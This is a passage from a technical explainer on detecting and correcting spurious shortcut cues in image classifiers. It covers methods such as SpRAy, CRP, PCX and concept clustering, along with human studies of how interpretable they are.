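P-ClArC works as intended only if everything else the network needs is perpendicular to v. If the direction for "source tag" overlaps with the one for "grass", the projection also removes some information about grass. The projection also applies to every class, although a pattern that is spurious for one class may be valid evidence for another. Deleting the affected images and retraining avoids the projection, but it leaves less training data and takes more computation.

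### Brain scans without skulls

Medical researchers have used the same tools to study a cue that their own preprocessing may introduce. Programs that analyse brain scans often start with *skull-stripping*, which blanks out everything except the brain. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this step changes what a classifier learns. The study used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex.

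They trained the same small network on eight versions of the scans. Four showed the whole head and four showed only the brain. In each group, one version kept the original shades of grey, and the other three turned every point above a brightness threshold white and the rest black. Thresholding removed the difference in texture between grey and white matter, where the disease also causes changes, but kept much of the brain's shape. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on test scans from the same database, ADNI, and on scans from the researchers' own region. The thresholds are percentages of the typical brightness of white matter.

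| Version | Whole head, ADNI | Whole head, local | Brain only, ADNI | Brain only, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1 | 72.3 | 81.6 | 72.9 |
| Threshold 13.75% | about 63 | 52.5 | 78.1 | 58.5 |
| Threshold 27.5% | 72.7 | 51.9 | 79.6 | 52.2 |
| Threshold 41.25% | 78.0 | 69.5 | 81.6 | about 68 |

Skull-stripping raised the accuracy on ADNI by about ten points, and removing the texture afterwards lowered it by at most 3.5 points. The average LRP map of the network trained on stripped scans was concentrated on the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mainly on volume and outline, which skull-stripping makes easy to see.

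Whether this is a shortcut is debatable, because Alzheimer's disease does shrink the brain and doctors use brain volume as a marker. The stronger reason for concern is that the ten-point advantage disappeared on the local scans. The researchers found that skull-stripping had shifted the measured brain volumes in the local data relative to ADNI, which could explain the drop. This shift cannot be the only cause, since two of the whole-head versions also fell to near chance.

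The evidence came mostly from comparing networks trained on different versions of the scans, and clustering played a supporting role. The researchers compared three networks in detail. With SpRAy, only the maps of the network trained on whole heads with the highest threshold formed groups that matched patients and healthy people. One of these groups had relevance in the skull, an unexpected place to find evidence of Alzheimer's disease. But SpRAy was not well suited to finding the main effect, because every stripped scan has an artificial outline and there was no unaffected group from which to separate the affected scans.

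### A harder test

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on cues that they knew in advance. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of several small datasets with two classes and one spurious cue:

| Dataset | What the network should predict | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
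| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains cancer | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each dataset had 1,000 images for training and validation, except Follicles, which they used unchanged. In the "symmetric" versions, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images in each class, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the "asymmetric" versions, the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other.

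The networks learned the cues. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly, but on new images its average accuracy over the four combinations of class and cue was 51.1%, barely better than guessing.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label every image by its cue. On Squares, almost all the labels were correct. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. This watermark may have been harder to detect than the one in the horse pictures, because every image had one and only its opacity varied. On CelebA Blond, SpRAy produced no usable labels.

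These results took a lot of manual work. Running k-means or other standard algorithms on the eigenvectors almost never gave usable labels, probably because the groups differed so much in size, so the researchers plotted the images in two dimensions and drew boundaries around the groups by hand. The choice of layer for the attributions affected the labels more than any other setting. An intermediate layer worked best for the simple background cue in Squares, and one of the last two layers worked best for most of the other cues. The researchers doubt that someone who did not already know the cue would have reached the same labels. Clear heatmaps did not predict success, which seemed to depend on whether maps within a group resembled each other and differed from those in other groups.

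Sometimes SpRAy grouped the images by something other than the cue it was meant to recover, which counted as a failure in this test. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images partly covered by a black bar, and in CelebA Blond it grouped people by background colour. But the black bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network may well have used it, and an analyst looking for unknown cues would have wanted to see that cluster.

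Many correction methods depend on cue labels, so the quality of the labels matters. Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC using the true cue labels with P-ClArC using SpRAy's labels, wherever SpRAy's were good enough to try. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups, in per cent. The last column shows Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which needs no cue labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
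|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 91.5 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 83.9 |

P-ClArC improved every network even with SpRAy's labels, though by only about one point on Camelyon17. Small differences in this table mean little because, for every dataset except Follicles, the researchers chose the settings using only two validation images per rare group. A later variant, RR-ClArC, continues the training with a penalty on the TCAV slope for the cue, but it was less reliable. On Follicles, it reached 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's, which is worse than no correction.

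CFKD edits each image until the prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the cue has changed, the edited image joins the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions, even when the other methods had the true cue labels. However, the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which an analyst would not normally have. A human expert would have to judge thousands of edited images instead. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

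### Same place, different content

SpRAy compares pixel maps cell by cell, so it groups them by where the relevance lies as well as by what is there. In a 2 × 2 grid, relevance on a tag in the bottom left corner gives the map (0, 0, 1, 0), and relevance on the same tag in the bottom right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). These maps are as far apart as those of two unrelated objects in different cells. But a tag in one image and a hoof in another have identical maps if they are in the same cell.

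The horse results show the first problem. SpRAy split one cue, the source tag, into two clusters, probably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same shape moved the tag to different parts of the grid. Coarser grids hide small shifts but also merge neighbouring objects. SpRAy would probably work poorly on the black boxes that Boubekki and colleagues placed at random in chest X-rays, since the relevance would move with the box. A colour cast is a different problem because it covers the whole picture, including the objects the network is supposed to use. Delzer and Bender therefore clustered the relevance of units inside the network, where different patterns can have separate channels even if they overlap in the picture.

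SpRAy also cannot determine whether a strategy is wrong. The hurdles are a useful clue for searching a collection of sports photographs, but a poor one for detecting horses on a road. Anders and colleagues acknowledge that calling a feature spurious often depends on domain knowledge and on what people expect the model to do. The analyst also has to work out what the members of a cluster share, and someone who didn't know about the padding step might have mistaken the blue strips for ordinary sky.

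Finally, a cue that affects every image of a class in the same way may not produce a separate cluster. The Fisher vector classifier recognised almost all boats by the water in the lower half of the picture, and often treated the boats as evidence against the class. SpRAy flagged this class, but only because one or two small groups stood slightly apart from the rest. The average map of all the boat pictures showed the problem directly, so checking a class's average map is worthwhile even when the eigenvalues indicate a single cluster.

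## Clustering predictions by the internal features they rely on

SpRAy's pixel maps depend on where a cue appears in the image. To avoid this, analysts can stop the backward pass at a hidden layer and add up each channel's relevance over all positions. This gives each prediction a *relevance profile*, a list of how much each channel contributed to the class score. Analysts can then group predictions with similar profiles, even when the evidence appears in different parts of the image.

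Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, compared the two approaches on a ResNet-50 that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. Some of the photographs include a ruler. Arranging the melanoma pictures by pixel map left those with rulers scattered among the rest. The ruler pictures formed a cluster when the researchers used profiles from a late layer, taking each channel's maximum relevance instead of the sum. Both approaches found a black circle, like the edge of the view through a microscope, that appears in similar places because it surrounds the lesion.

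### Active but irrelevant

A channel's activation measures how strongly its pattern is present. Its relevance measures how much that raised or lowered the score of one class. Suppose the last layer of a network has three channels, which respond to horses, source tags and grass, and the weights for the class "horse" are 1, 1 and 0. The relevance of each channel is its activation multiplied by its weight:

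| Photograph | Activations (horse, tag, grass) | Relevances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: horse in a meadow | (4, 0, 6) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| B: horse in a stable | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| C: distant horse in a meadow, with a tag | (1, 3, 6) | (1, 3, 0) | 4 |

A's activations are closer to C's (a distance of 4.2) than to B's (a distance of 6), because A and C both contain a lot of grass. But A and B have identical relevance scores, while C's differ because the network recognises C mainly by its tag.

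The same activation can also count for one class and against another. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer et al., 2022) examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all responded to buttons and keys, so an analyst who looked only at activations could have dismissed them as duplicates. In a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons supported the class "remote control", one for keyboard layouts counted against it, and the fourth had no effect. In a picture of a laptop, the round-button channels counted against the class "laptop" and the keyboard channel supported it. The fourth channel mattered for typewriters.

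### One map per channel

A relevance profile gives the size of each channel's contribution, but not where in the picture it came from. Achtibat and colleagues find the location with *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP). It works like layer-wise relevance propagation, except that at a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of all unselected channels to zero before continuing to the pixels. Unit j in that layer passes the following relevance to unit i below it:

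Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) mⱼ Rⱼ.

Here mⱼ is 1 if unit j belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. The rest is the ordinary rule. In photograph C, selecting the tag channel gives a map whose pixels sum to 3, and selecting the horse channel gives one whose pixels sum to 1. The two maps add up to the ordinary map, whose pixels sum to 4.

Analysts usually find out what a channel responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the channel was most relevant, which they call *relevance maximisation*. They tried this on a picture of a safe with a faint watermark, examining the channels that made the watermark relevant. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images with the highest relevance showed more specifically that the network used them to detect written characters.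 The researchers then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another and concluded that the watermark helped the network but did not decide the prediction.

One of these channels also contributed to recognising watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and screws, so the cue affected many classes. But the network used the same channel to detect puma whiskers and the threads of spider webs, so removing it would also remove some legitimate evidence.

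CRP also helped people notice a spurious cue, at least when they knew what to look for. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network to rely on a black border and another to ignore it, and assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods. With CRP, people recognised the border's influence in 89% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 73%. The next best method, an ordinary heatmap method called Grad-CAM, scored 75% and 53%. Participants nevertheless rated CRP the least clear of the five.

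### Prototypes and unusual predictions

Even a single prediction can involve hundreds of channels, and nobody can study all their maps for thousands of images. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, therefore summarise each class by a few typical profiles. Their method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), has four steps:

1. Compute the relevance profile ν of every training image of the class, and divide it by the sum of its absolute values.
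2. Fit a *Gaussian mixture* to the profiles. This describes them as a blend of several bell-shaped clouds, called components.
3. For each component, find the training image whose profile is nearest the centre. This image illustrates the *prototype*, a typical strategy for recognising the class.
4. For a new prediction, compute how likely its profile is under the mixture.

The mixture has the density

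p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Cᵢ),

where λᵢ is the weight of component i and μᵢ is its centre. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The covariance matrix Cᵢ describes how widely the component spreads in each direction, and which channels tend to rise and fall together. With n channels, each component has the density

N(ν; μ, C) = exp(−½ (ν − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (ν − μ)) / √((2π)ⁿ det C).

The covariance matrix is the main difference from k-means. Suppose that within one component, the relevances of "horse" and "tag" vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05. A profile 0.2 above the centre on "horse" is one standard deviation away, while a profile 0.2 above it on "tag" is four away. Both are equally far from the centre in Euclidean distance, but the second is about 1,800 times less likely.

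PCX uses the logarithm of p(ν) to measure how usual a prediction is. The difference ν − μᵢ indicates what is unusual about it. In one picture of a flamingo, for example, water contributed more than in the nearest prototype and the colour red contributed less.

To test whether the components correspond to real strategies, Dreyer and colleagues needed images whose strategy they already knew. They used species as a stand-in, taking eight ImageNet classes from one animal family, such as cats, and fitting eight components. *Coverage* is the percentage of new predictions assigned to the right species, for which guessing would give 12.5%. In a second test, the mixture had to distinguish these eight species from five others in the same family. The outlier score is the chance, in per cent, that it rates a random outlier as less usual than a random member of the eight, so guessing gives 50. Each cell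 lists the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, averaged over layers:

| Profiles and method | Coverage | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activations, Gaussian mixture | 24.8 / 41.6 / 36.1 | 55.8 / 60.8 / 60.2 |
| Relevances, k-means | 55.7 / 62.8 / 66.9 | 69.0 / 76.7 / 77.6 |
| Relevances, Gaussian mixture | 56.4 / 66.5 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 78.8 / 82.8 |

Replacing activations with relevances made far more difference than replacing k-means with a Gaussian mixture. But the test probably favours relevances, because relevance is always computed for a particular class. The profile of a lynx image therefore also carries information about the network's weights for "lynx". This information can't help separate strategies within one class, since they share the same output. Activations also gave prototypes that varied less across subsets of the training images. On VGG-16, their similarity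 across subsets was about 99%, compared with 92% for relevances.

Dreyer and colleagues also used the likelihood to detect images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on 200 bird species, PCX scored 98.0 on average, while the best of three established methods scored 92.0. An established method that uses only the class scores did slightly better than PCX for networks trained on CIFAR-10 (89.5 compared with 87.2) and ImageNet (99.6 compared with 99.1). PCX used only one component per class in these tests, so the results support the likelihood measure but not the division into strategies.

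### Spurious cues can be typical

PCX covers ordinary predictions as well as the outliers on which many searches for spurious cues concentrate. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most relevant concept of the main prototype was a grey Chinese watermark spread over the whole picture. A separate group of outliers showed cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of components, the cats got their own prototype.

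Other prototypes exposed faults in the dataset. The class "tiger cat" contained tigers, and "passenger car", which is meant for railway carriages, contained buses. For "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype relied on military uniforms. Random cropping during training had removed some soldiers' heads from the images, so the network had to predict the class without seeing a helmet.

A high likelihood doesn't guarantee a sound prediction. In the test with unrelated datasets, PCX accepted a blurry picture that the network had labelled "Windsor tie". Many training pictures of ties are low-resolution, so relying on blur was normal for that class. A low likelihood doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong either, because, as Pahde and colleagues point out, an outlier may be a medically valid strategy that is seldom needed.

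*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (Heydari, Said and colleagues, 2026) extended PCX to a network that finds cars in drone pictures of floods. With four components, the prototypes were white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The researchers clustered channels from the start of the network, where colour is prominent, so a later layer might have given a different division. The blurry group covered 11% of the training examples. Its average profile had a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average for all cars, so the channels that usually supported a detection mostly counted against one in this group.

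In one picture, the network wrongly detected a window in a roof as a white car. PCX flagged the detection as an outlier because a channel for the side windows of white vehicles contributed far more than usual. An operator would want this kind of warning, but one example does not show how many errors PCX would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Strategic cluster graphs

PCX normally treats each channel as a concept. Fel and colleagues instead extract concepts from the penultimate layer with non-negative matrix factorisation, then measure how important each concept was for each image. In that layer, a concept's importance is its contribution to the class score. To make a *strategic cluster graph*, they arrange the images in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together, and colour each image by its most important concept.

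For "espresso", the graph for a ResNet-50 had five colours, each marking what the network relied on: bubbles and foam, latte art, transparent cups with foam and black liquid, the handle of the cup, and the coffee in the cup. Relying on the coffee in the cup was the most common strategy. Two espresso pictures that both contain a handle and foam can be far apart in the graph because the network recognised one by the handle and the other by the foam.

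Fel and colleagues describe each concept by two numbers. *Prevalence* is how often it is the most important concept, and *reliability* is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important, the network was right only 40% of the time. That figure comes from few images, because three concepts share the remaining 10% of images. The graph also helps explain errors, such as the network labelling an orange "lemon" because of its peel, and a cathedral roof "lemon" because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

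The colours can exaggerate the differences between images. If the importances of foam and handle are 0.51 and 0.49 in one picture and 0.49 and 0.51 in another, the pictures get different colours even though the network relied on the two features almost equally in both. UMAP can also distort the distances between groups, so a wide gap in the graph does not necessarily mean that two strategies have little in common.

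### When the assumptions fail

Relevance profiles are easiest to interpret if each channel responds to one pattern, but many channels respond to more than one. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a channel that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. A prediction based on the dog and one based on the maze would give this channel the same relevance, so PCX could put them in one group. Conversely, if several channels encode the same concept, two predictions that rely on it can have different profiles.

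To separate a channel's meanings, PURE takes the 100 images that activate the channel most and computes, for each image, how much each channel in the layer below contributed to the activation. Then k-means divides these lists of contributions into two or more groups, which serve as "virtual" channels. Grouping the images by their activations worked less well, because activations reflect everything in the picture. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations also varied with unrelated aeroplanes and boats. The evaluation relied on similarity scores from the vision model CLIP, so it does not establish that people would find the new groups clearer.

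*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the channel itself. It also groups the contributions from the layer below, then divides the channel's incoming weights among new subunits. Suppose a channel has the weights (2, 3, 1) for fur, maze lines and brightness. One subunit gets (2, 0, 0.5) and the other gets (0, 3, 0.5), because brightness matters equally to both. For the input (1, 0, 2), the subunits output 3 and 1, which add up to the original 4. The sum matches the channel's original output for every input, so the network's predictions don't change.

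On DINOv2, a large vision transformer, DUNE raised a score for the similarity of a unit's top images from 36.2 to 64.9, while the best sparse autoencoder tested reached 56.9. However, DUNE splits each channel separately, so subunits of different channels may represent the same concept. It also increased the number of units eightfold in this test, which would make a Gaussian mixture harder to fit.

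The choice of attribution rule matters as much as the choice of channels. In the coverage test on EfficientNet-B0, the standard version of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 71.3%, while multiplying each activation by its gradient scored 50.8%. On VGG-16, the two rules scored 56.4% and 56.2%. A poor rule can therefore produce groups that reflect its errors instead of the network's strategies. There is no agreed way to choose a rule. Heydari and colleagues found that the standard version did best when they removed channels in order of relevance, but they cite tests against known object locations in which a different version did better.

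Gaussian mixtures also assume that each strategy forms a compact group. If flamingo pictures range smoothly from no water to a lot of it, a Gaussian mixture still splits them into groups, as k-means would, and the boundaries between those groups mean little. Dreyer and colleagues found that adding components improved coverage but made the prototypes less stable.

Covariance estimates become unreliable when there are few images. A late layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, so each covariance matrix contains 131,328 different numbers. Dividing an ImageNet class of about 1,300 training images among eight components leaves an average of roughly 160 images for each. With fewer images than channels, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the density formula cannot be used without an adjustment, such as adding a small constant to the variances. The size of that constant affects which predictions count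 as unusual.

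## Testing clusters on people

An algorithm can find groups in a network's activations or attributions, but it takes people to tell whether a group is recognisable. Researchers mostly use four tasks for this:

| Task | What a participant does | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the intruder | Picks the image that doesn't belong with the others | The members of the cluster look alike | Which shared feature people saw |
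| Name the cluster | Describes the cluster in a word or two | People attach similar meanings to it | Whether the network responds to the same thing |
| Match a region | Looks at a highlighted part of an image and picks the cluster it belongs to | People can tell the clusters apart | Whether any of the clusters affects the prediction |
| Predict the output | Studies explained predictions, then guesses the network's answers for new images | The explanations help people anticipate the network | Whether people have understood the reason for its answers |

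### Intruders and names

Ghorbani and colleagues used the first two tasks to test ACE. In the intruder test, about 30 people answered 15 questions about ACE's clusters and 15 about concepts that people had labelled by hand. Each question showed six images, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Participants found the intruder in 99% of the questions on ACE's clusters and 97% of those on hand-labelled concepts. Both scores were so close to 100% that the test was too easy to show whether ACE's clusters are better than human labels.

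In a second test, 30 people compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the cluster 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, about 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words made up 77% of the answers.

For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These 27 were probably looking at the same thing, so counting matching words understates how much they agreed. But an analyst may need to know whether the network responds to faces or to whole people, and can't tell from these names.

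Intruder questions can be ambiguous in the same way. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study with 72 participants and includes a question whose intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. People could answer correctly with different concepts in mind, by noticing either the colour or the kind of animal.

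The difficulty also depends on where the intruder comes from. In *CRAFT*, it came from a different concept of the same class, so a question might include one picture of a chainsaw's engine among pictures of its blade. With five crops per question, 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and 37 other people found it 61% of the time. For the sub-concepts that CRAFT extracts from an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, but only the second group's increase was statistically significant.

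The researchers also showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group it fit better. Both audiences chose the sub-concept about three times out of four. This comparison favours sub-concepts, because a narrower group that contains the crop will usually resemble it more closely, even if dividing the concept that way means little.

### Matching a region to a cluster

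Zhang and colleagues designed a harder task to compare NMF, k-means and PCA as ways of extracting concepts. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, each illustrated by five example images. They had to pick the concept that matched the region and describe each concept in one or two words.

The researchers divided 157 people into nine groups, one for each combination of method and setting. Everyone practised on five images and then answered 15 test questions. The five candidates were the concepts with the highest weights for the class, out of ten extracted. The table gives the average percentage of correct matches, for which guessing would give 20%:

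| Network and dataset | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three settings, but significantly better than k-means only on Inception-V3. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude only that NMF's concepts are at least as interpretable as those from clustering. They used k-means on the feature maps of whole photographs as a stand-in for ACE, so the results provide little evidence about clusters of cut-out segments.

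Participants judged their own understanding poorly. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, the PCA group made half as many correct matches as the NMF group, but both groups reported an average confidence of about 78%. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense therefore can't replace testing whether they understand it.

Zhang and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, presumably to remove careless answers. But careful participants who don't understand the concepts also have to guess. On 15 questions with five options each, about 40% of people who guess every answer will score below 20%, and the rest will average about 27%. Excluding the low scorers can therefore make a method with incomprehensible concepts look slightly better than it is.

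Grobrügge and colleagues adapted the task to compare HU-MCD with ACE and MCD, and used the same exclusion rule. Each of their 41 participants answered five questions per method, covering five classes. For each question, the researchers drew five candidates at random from the class's ten most influential concepts and showed ten examples of each. Participants also marked which candidates they recognised.

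| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the other candidates | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts in a class | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

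The last two rows compare descriptions by the cosine similarity of word vectors, so "wheel" and "tyre" count as close. For MCD, the two values are almost equal, which means that different people's descriptions of one concept were hardly more alike than descriptions of two different concepts. This explains how participants could recognise half of MCD's concepts but match only 31% of the regions. Many concepts made sense individually but looked too much alike.

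These accuracies are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues', because participants could choose up to three candidates or none. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, someone who always chose three at random would score 60%.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 58 participants, replacing HU-MCD with their own method, *ConEx*. ConEx uses a language model to list visual attributes of the class, such as a yellow beak, and a segmentation model to look for them in the images, so it involves no clustering. Participants matched 72% of its regions correctly, which is not surprising because its concepts start out as words. MCD scored 34%, close to its earlier result, but ACE scored 58%, about 15 points higher than before. The choice of classes may explain part of the change, since Elisha and colleagues drew five at random from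 ImageNet, while Grobrügge and colleagues chose from a fixed set of ten.

The reported p-values for the difference between ACE and MCD are puzzling. Elisha and colleagues give 0.028, and Grobrügge and colleagues give 0.029. The later study found a difference twice as large in a bigger sample, so its p-value should be far smaller.

### Why the results for ACE conflict

ACE scored 99% in one study and 43% in another mainly because the two tasks measure different things. People can spot an intruder if the members of one cluster look alike. To match a region, they also have to distinguish that cluster from four others in the same class.

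Suppose ACE returns five clusters for a kind of ship: wavy ocean, calm ocean, shiny ocean, hulls and sky. All five are perfectly coherent, so everyone can spot a hull among patches of wavy ocean. In a matching test, people always get the hulls and the sky right, but if they can't tell the three oceans apart, they are right only a third of the time on those. When each cluster is the target equally often, the average is

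(1 + 1 + 3 × ⅓) / 5 = 60%.

Duplicates like these are only part of the explanation, because Grobrügge and colleagues' participants also recognised fewer than half of ACE's concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues' second test was easier for a cluster to pass, because it compared the cluster with four random pieces of the same photographs. A cluster can be more meaningful than those pieces and still be hard to recognise.

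The results also depend on which clusters are tested. Ghorbani and colleagues tested 15 clusters per experiment, while ACE can return up to 2,500 for the 100 classes they studied. Grobrügge and colleagues included clusters ranked as low as tenth for each class, and the lower-ranked ones may be less clear. A match can also be counted as wrong because the method assigned the highlighted region to the wrong cluster.

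The matching result matters more to an analyst who wants to read ACE's output as a list of the patterns behind a class. The intruder result supports a narrower use, such as collecting similar patches for closer inspection. Both results can vary between studies, since two studies with nearly the same design differed by 15 points.

### Recognisable but irrelevant

A cluster can pass the first three tasks and still play no part in the network's prediction, because none of these tasks involves the prediction. The asphalt around police vans, which got a low importance score, is a likely example. The clusters come from h, the part of the network that computes the activations. Changing the rest of the network so that it labelled every police van a zebra would not change the clusters or people's answers about them. Selecting clusters by importance reduces the problem only if the importance score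 is accurate.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) argue for this reason, in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, that assigning images to concepts cannot measure what people have learned about the model. They tested whether people could discover a network's biases, using generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The two animals differ in the position of their legs, but their colour also partly predicts the class. The shape of the blocks is correlated with the class too, but is a weaker predictor.

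The researchers generated the pictures themselves, so they could change one attribute at a time and record how often the network's prediction changed. Changing the legs reversed the prediction in 41.7% of cases, colour in 7.1%, block shape in 3.9%, and the background, which was unrelated to the class, in 2.6%.

The main study had 240 participants, each of whom saw one kind of explanation and judged which attributes were relevant to the network. One kind showed concepts from a variant of ICE. The simplest kind was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the network's score. People who saw the sorted pictures identified the relevant attributes better than people who saw the concepts.

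The test was designed to be hard for concept methods. Highlighting a region cannot separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same place, and the position of the legs has meaning only relative to the body. The ICE variant also allowed negative numbers, because the network's activations could be negative, and its concepts correlated only weakly with the network's score. Other concept methods might therefore still help, but they should at least be compared with sorting pictures by score, which takes almost no effort.

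### Predicting the network's answers

The fourth task does involve the network's predictions. *CRAFT* applies a protocol first developed for heatmaps to three sets of classes: huskies and wolves, where the network is biased; leaves, where its strategy is not obvious to untrained people; and kit foxes and red foxes, where it makes puzzling mistakes. Participants study pictures with the network's predictions and explanations, then predict its answers for new pictures without explanations. The *utility* of a method is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the average accuracy of people who trained without explanations. A utility above 1 means that the explanations helped.

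Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 465 participants to test their own method, VisionLogic. It blurs parts of an image until an internal feature that supports the prediction switches off, and presents the blurred region as the evidence for that feature. They used pictures of otters and beavers because the leaf pictures were no longer available.

| Method | Huskies and wolves, original | Huskies and wolves, repeat | Leaves, original | Otters and beavers, repeat | Foxes, original | Foxes, repeat |
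|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | 1.34 | – | 1.10 | – | 0.90 | – |
| VisionLogic | – | 1.25 | – | 1.10 | – | 0.98 |

In the original experiment, people trained with CRAFT predicted the husky network's answers about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people without explanations. In the repeat, people trained with CRAFT scored slightly lower than those without explanations, but the difference was not significant. This may be because Geng and colleagues, to treat all methods alike, showed every explanation as boxes drawn on the image, without the example crops and heatmaps that CRAFT normally provides. If so, much of CRAFT's original benefit came from how it displayed the concepts.

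The repeat also used small groups of 18 to 45 people each. For otters and beavers, people without explanations were already right 89% of the time, so no method could have scored above 1.12. VisionLogic was significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves.

No concept method helped with the foxes in either experiment. In the original experiment, people trained with ACE were right 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those without explanations, so a recognisable concept can evidently lead people to the wrong rule.

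In both experiments, and in the matching studies of ICE, HU-MCD and ConEx, the researchers' own method performed best. Sixt and colleagues tested a concept method they had not invented, and it did worse than a sorted grid of pictures. This pattern is a reason to give the rankings less weight until teams with no method of their own repeat the comparisons.

### Noticing and removing a bad concept

To correct a model, people must also realise that a concept should not be there. In Achtibat and colleagues' experiment, most participants recognised the influence of a black border, but the border was a single visible feature and they knew what to look for. A spurious background is harder to notice when its only sign is that it recurs in several pictures.

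Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. For each decision, participants saw five other pictures that had supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five matched the original picture in some feature, the AI had used that feature. If the feature varied, the AI had ignored it. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

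| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

People rated the AI higher for using the three relevant features but did not penalise it for using the background, where the small difference was not statistically significant. Forty participants rated the constant and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred the constant one and five preferred the varied one, even though they had learned from an introductory video that overly similar pictures raise doubts about whether the AI will cope with new situations.

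Some participants may have noticed the repeated background and considered it harmless, since they were rating performance and nobody asked them to look for bias. The finding still matters for methods that present a cluster as a set of whole photographs, because someone who sees a cluster of people holding tench may take it as a sign that the network has learned the class well.

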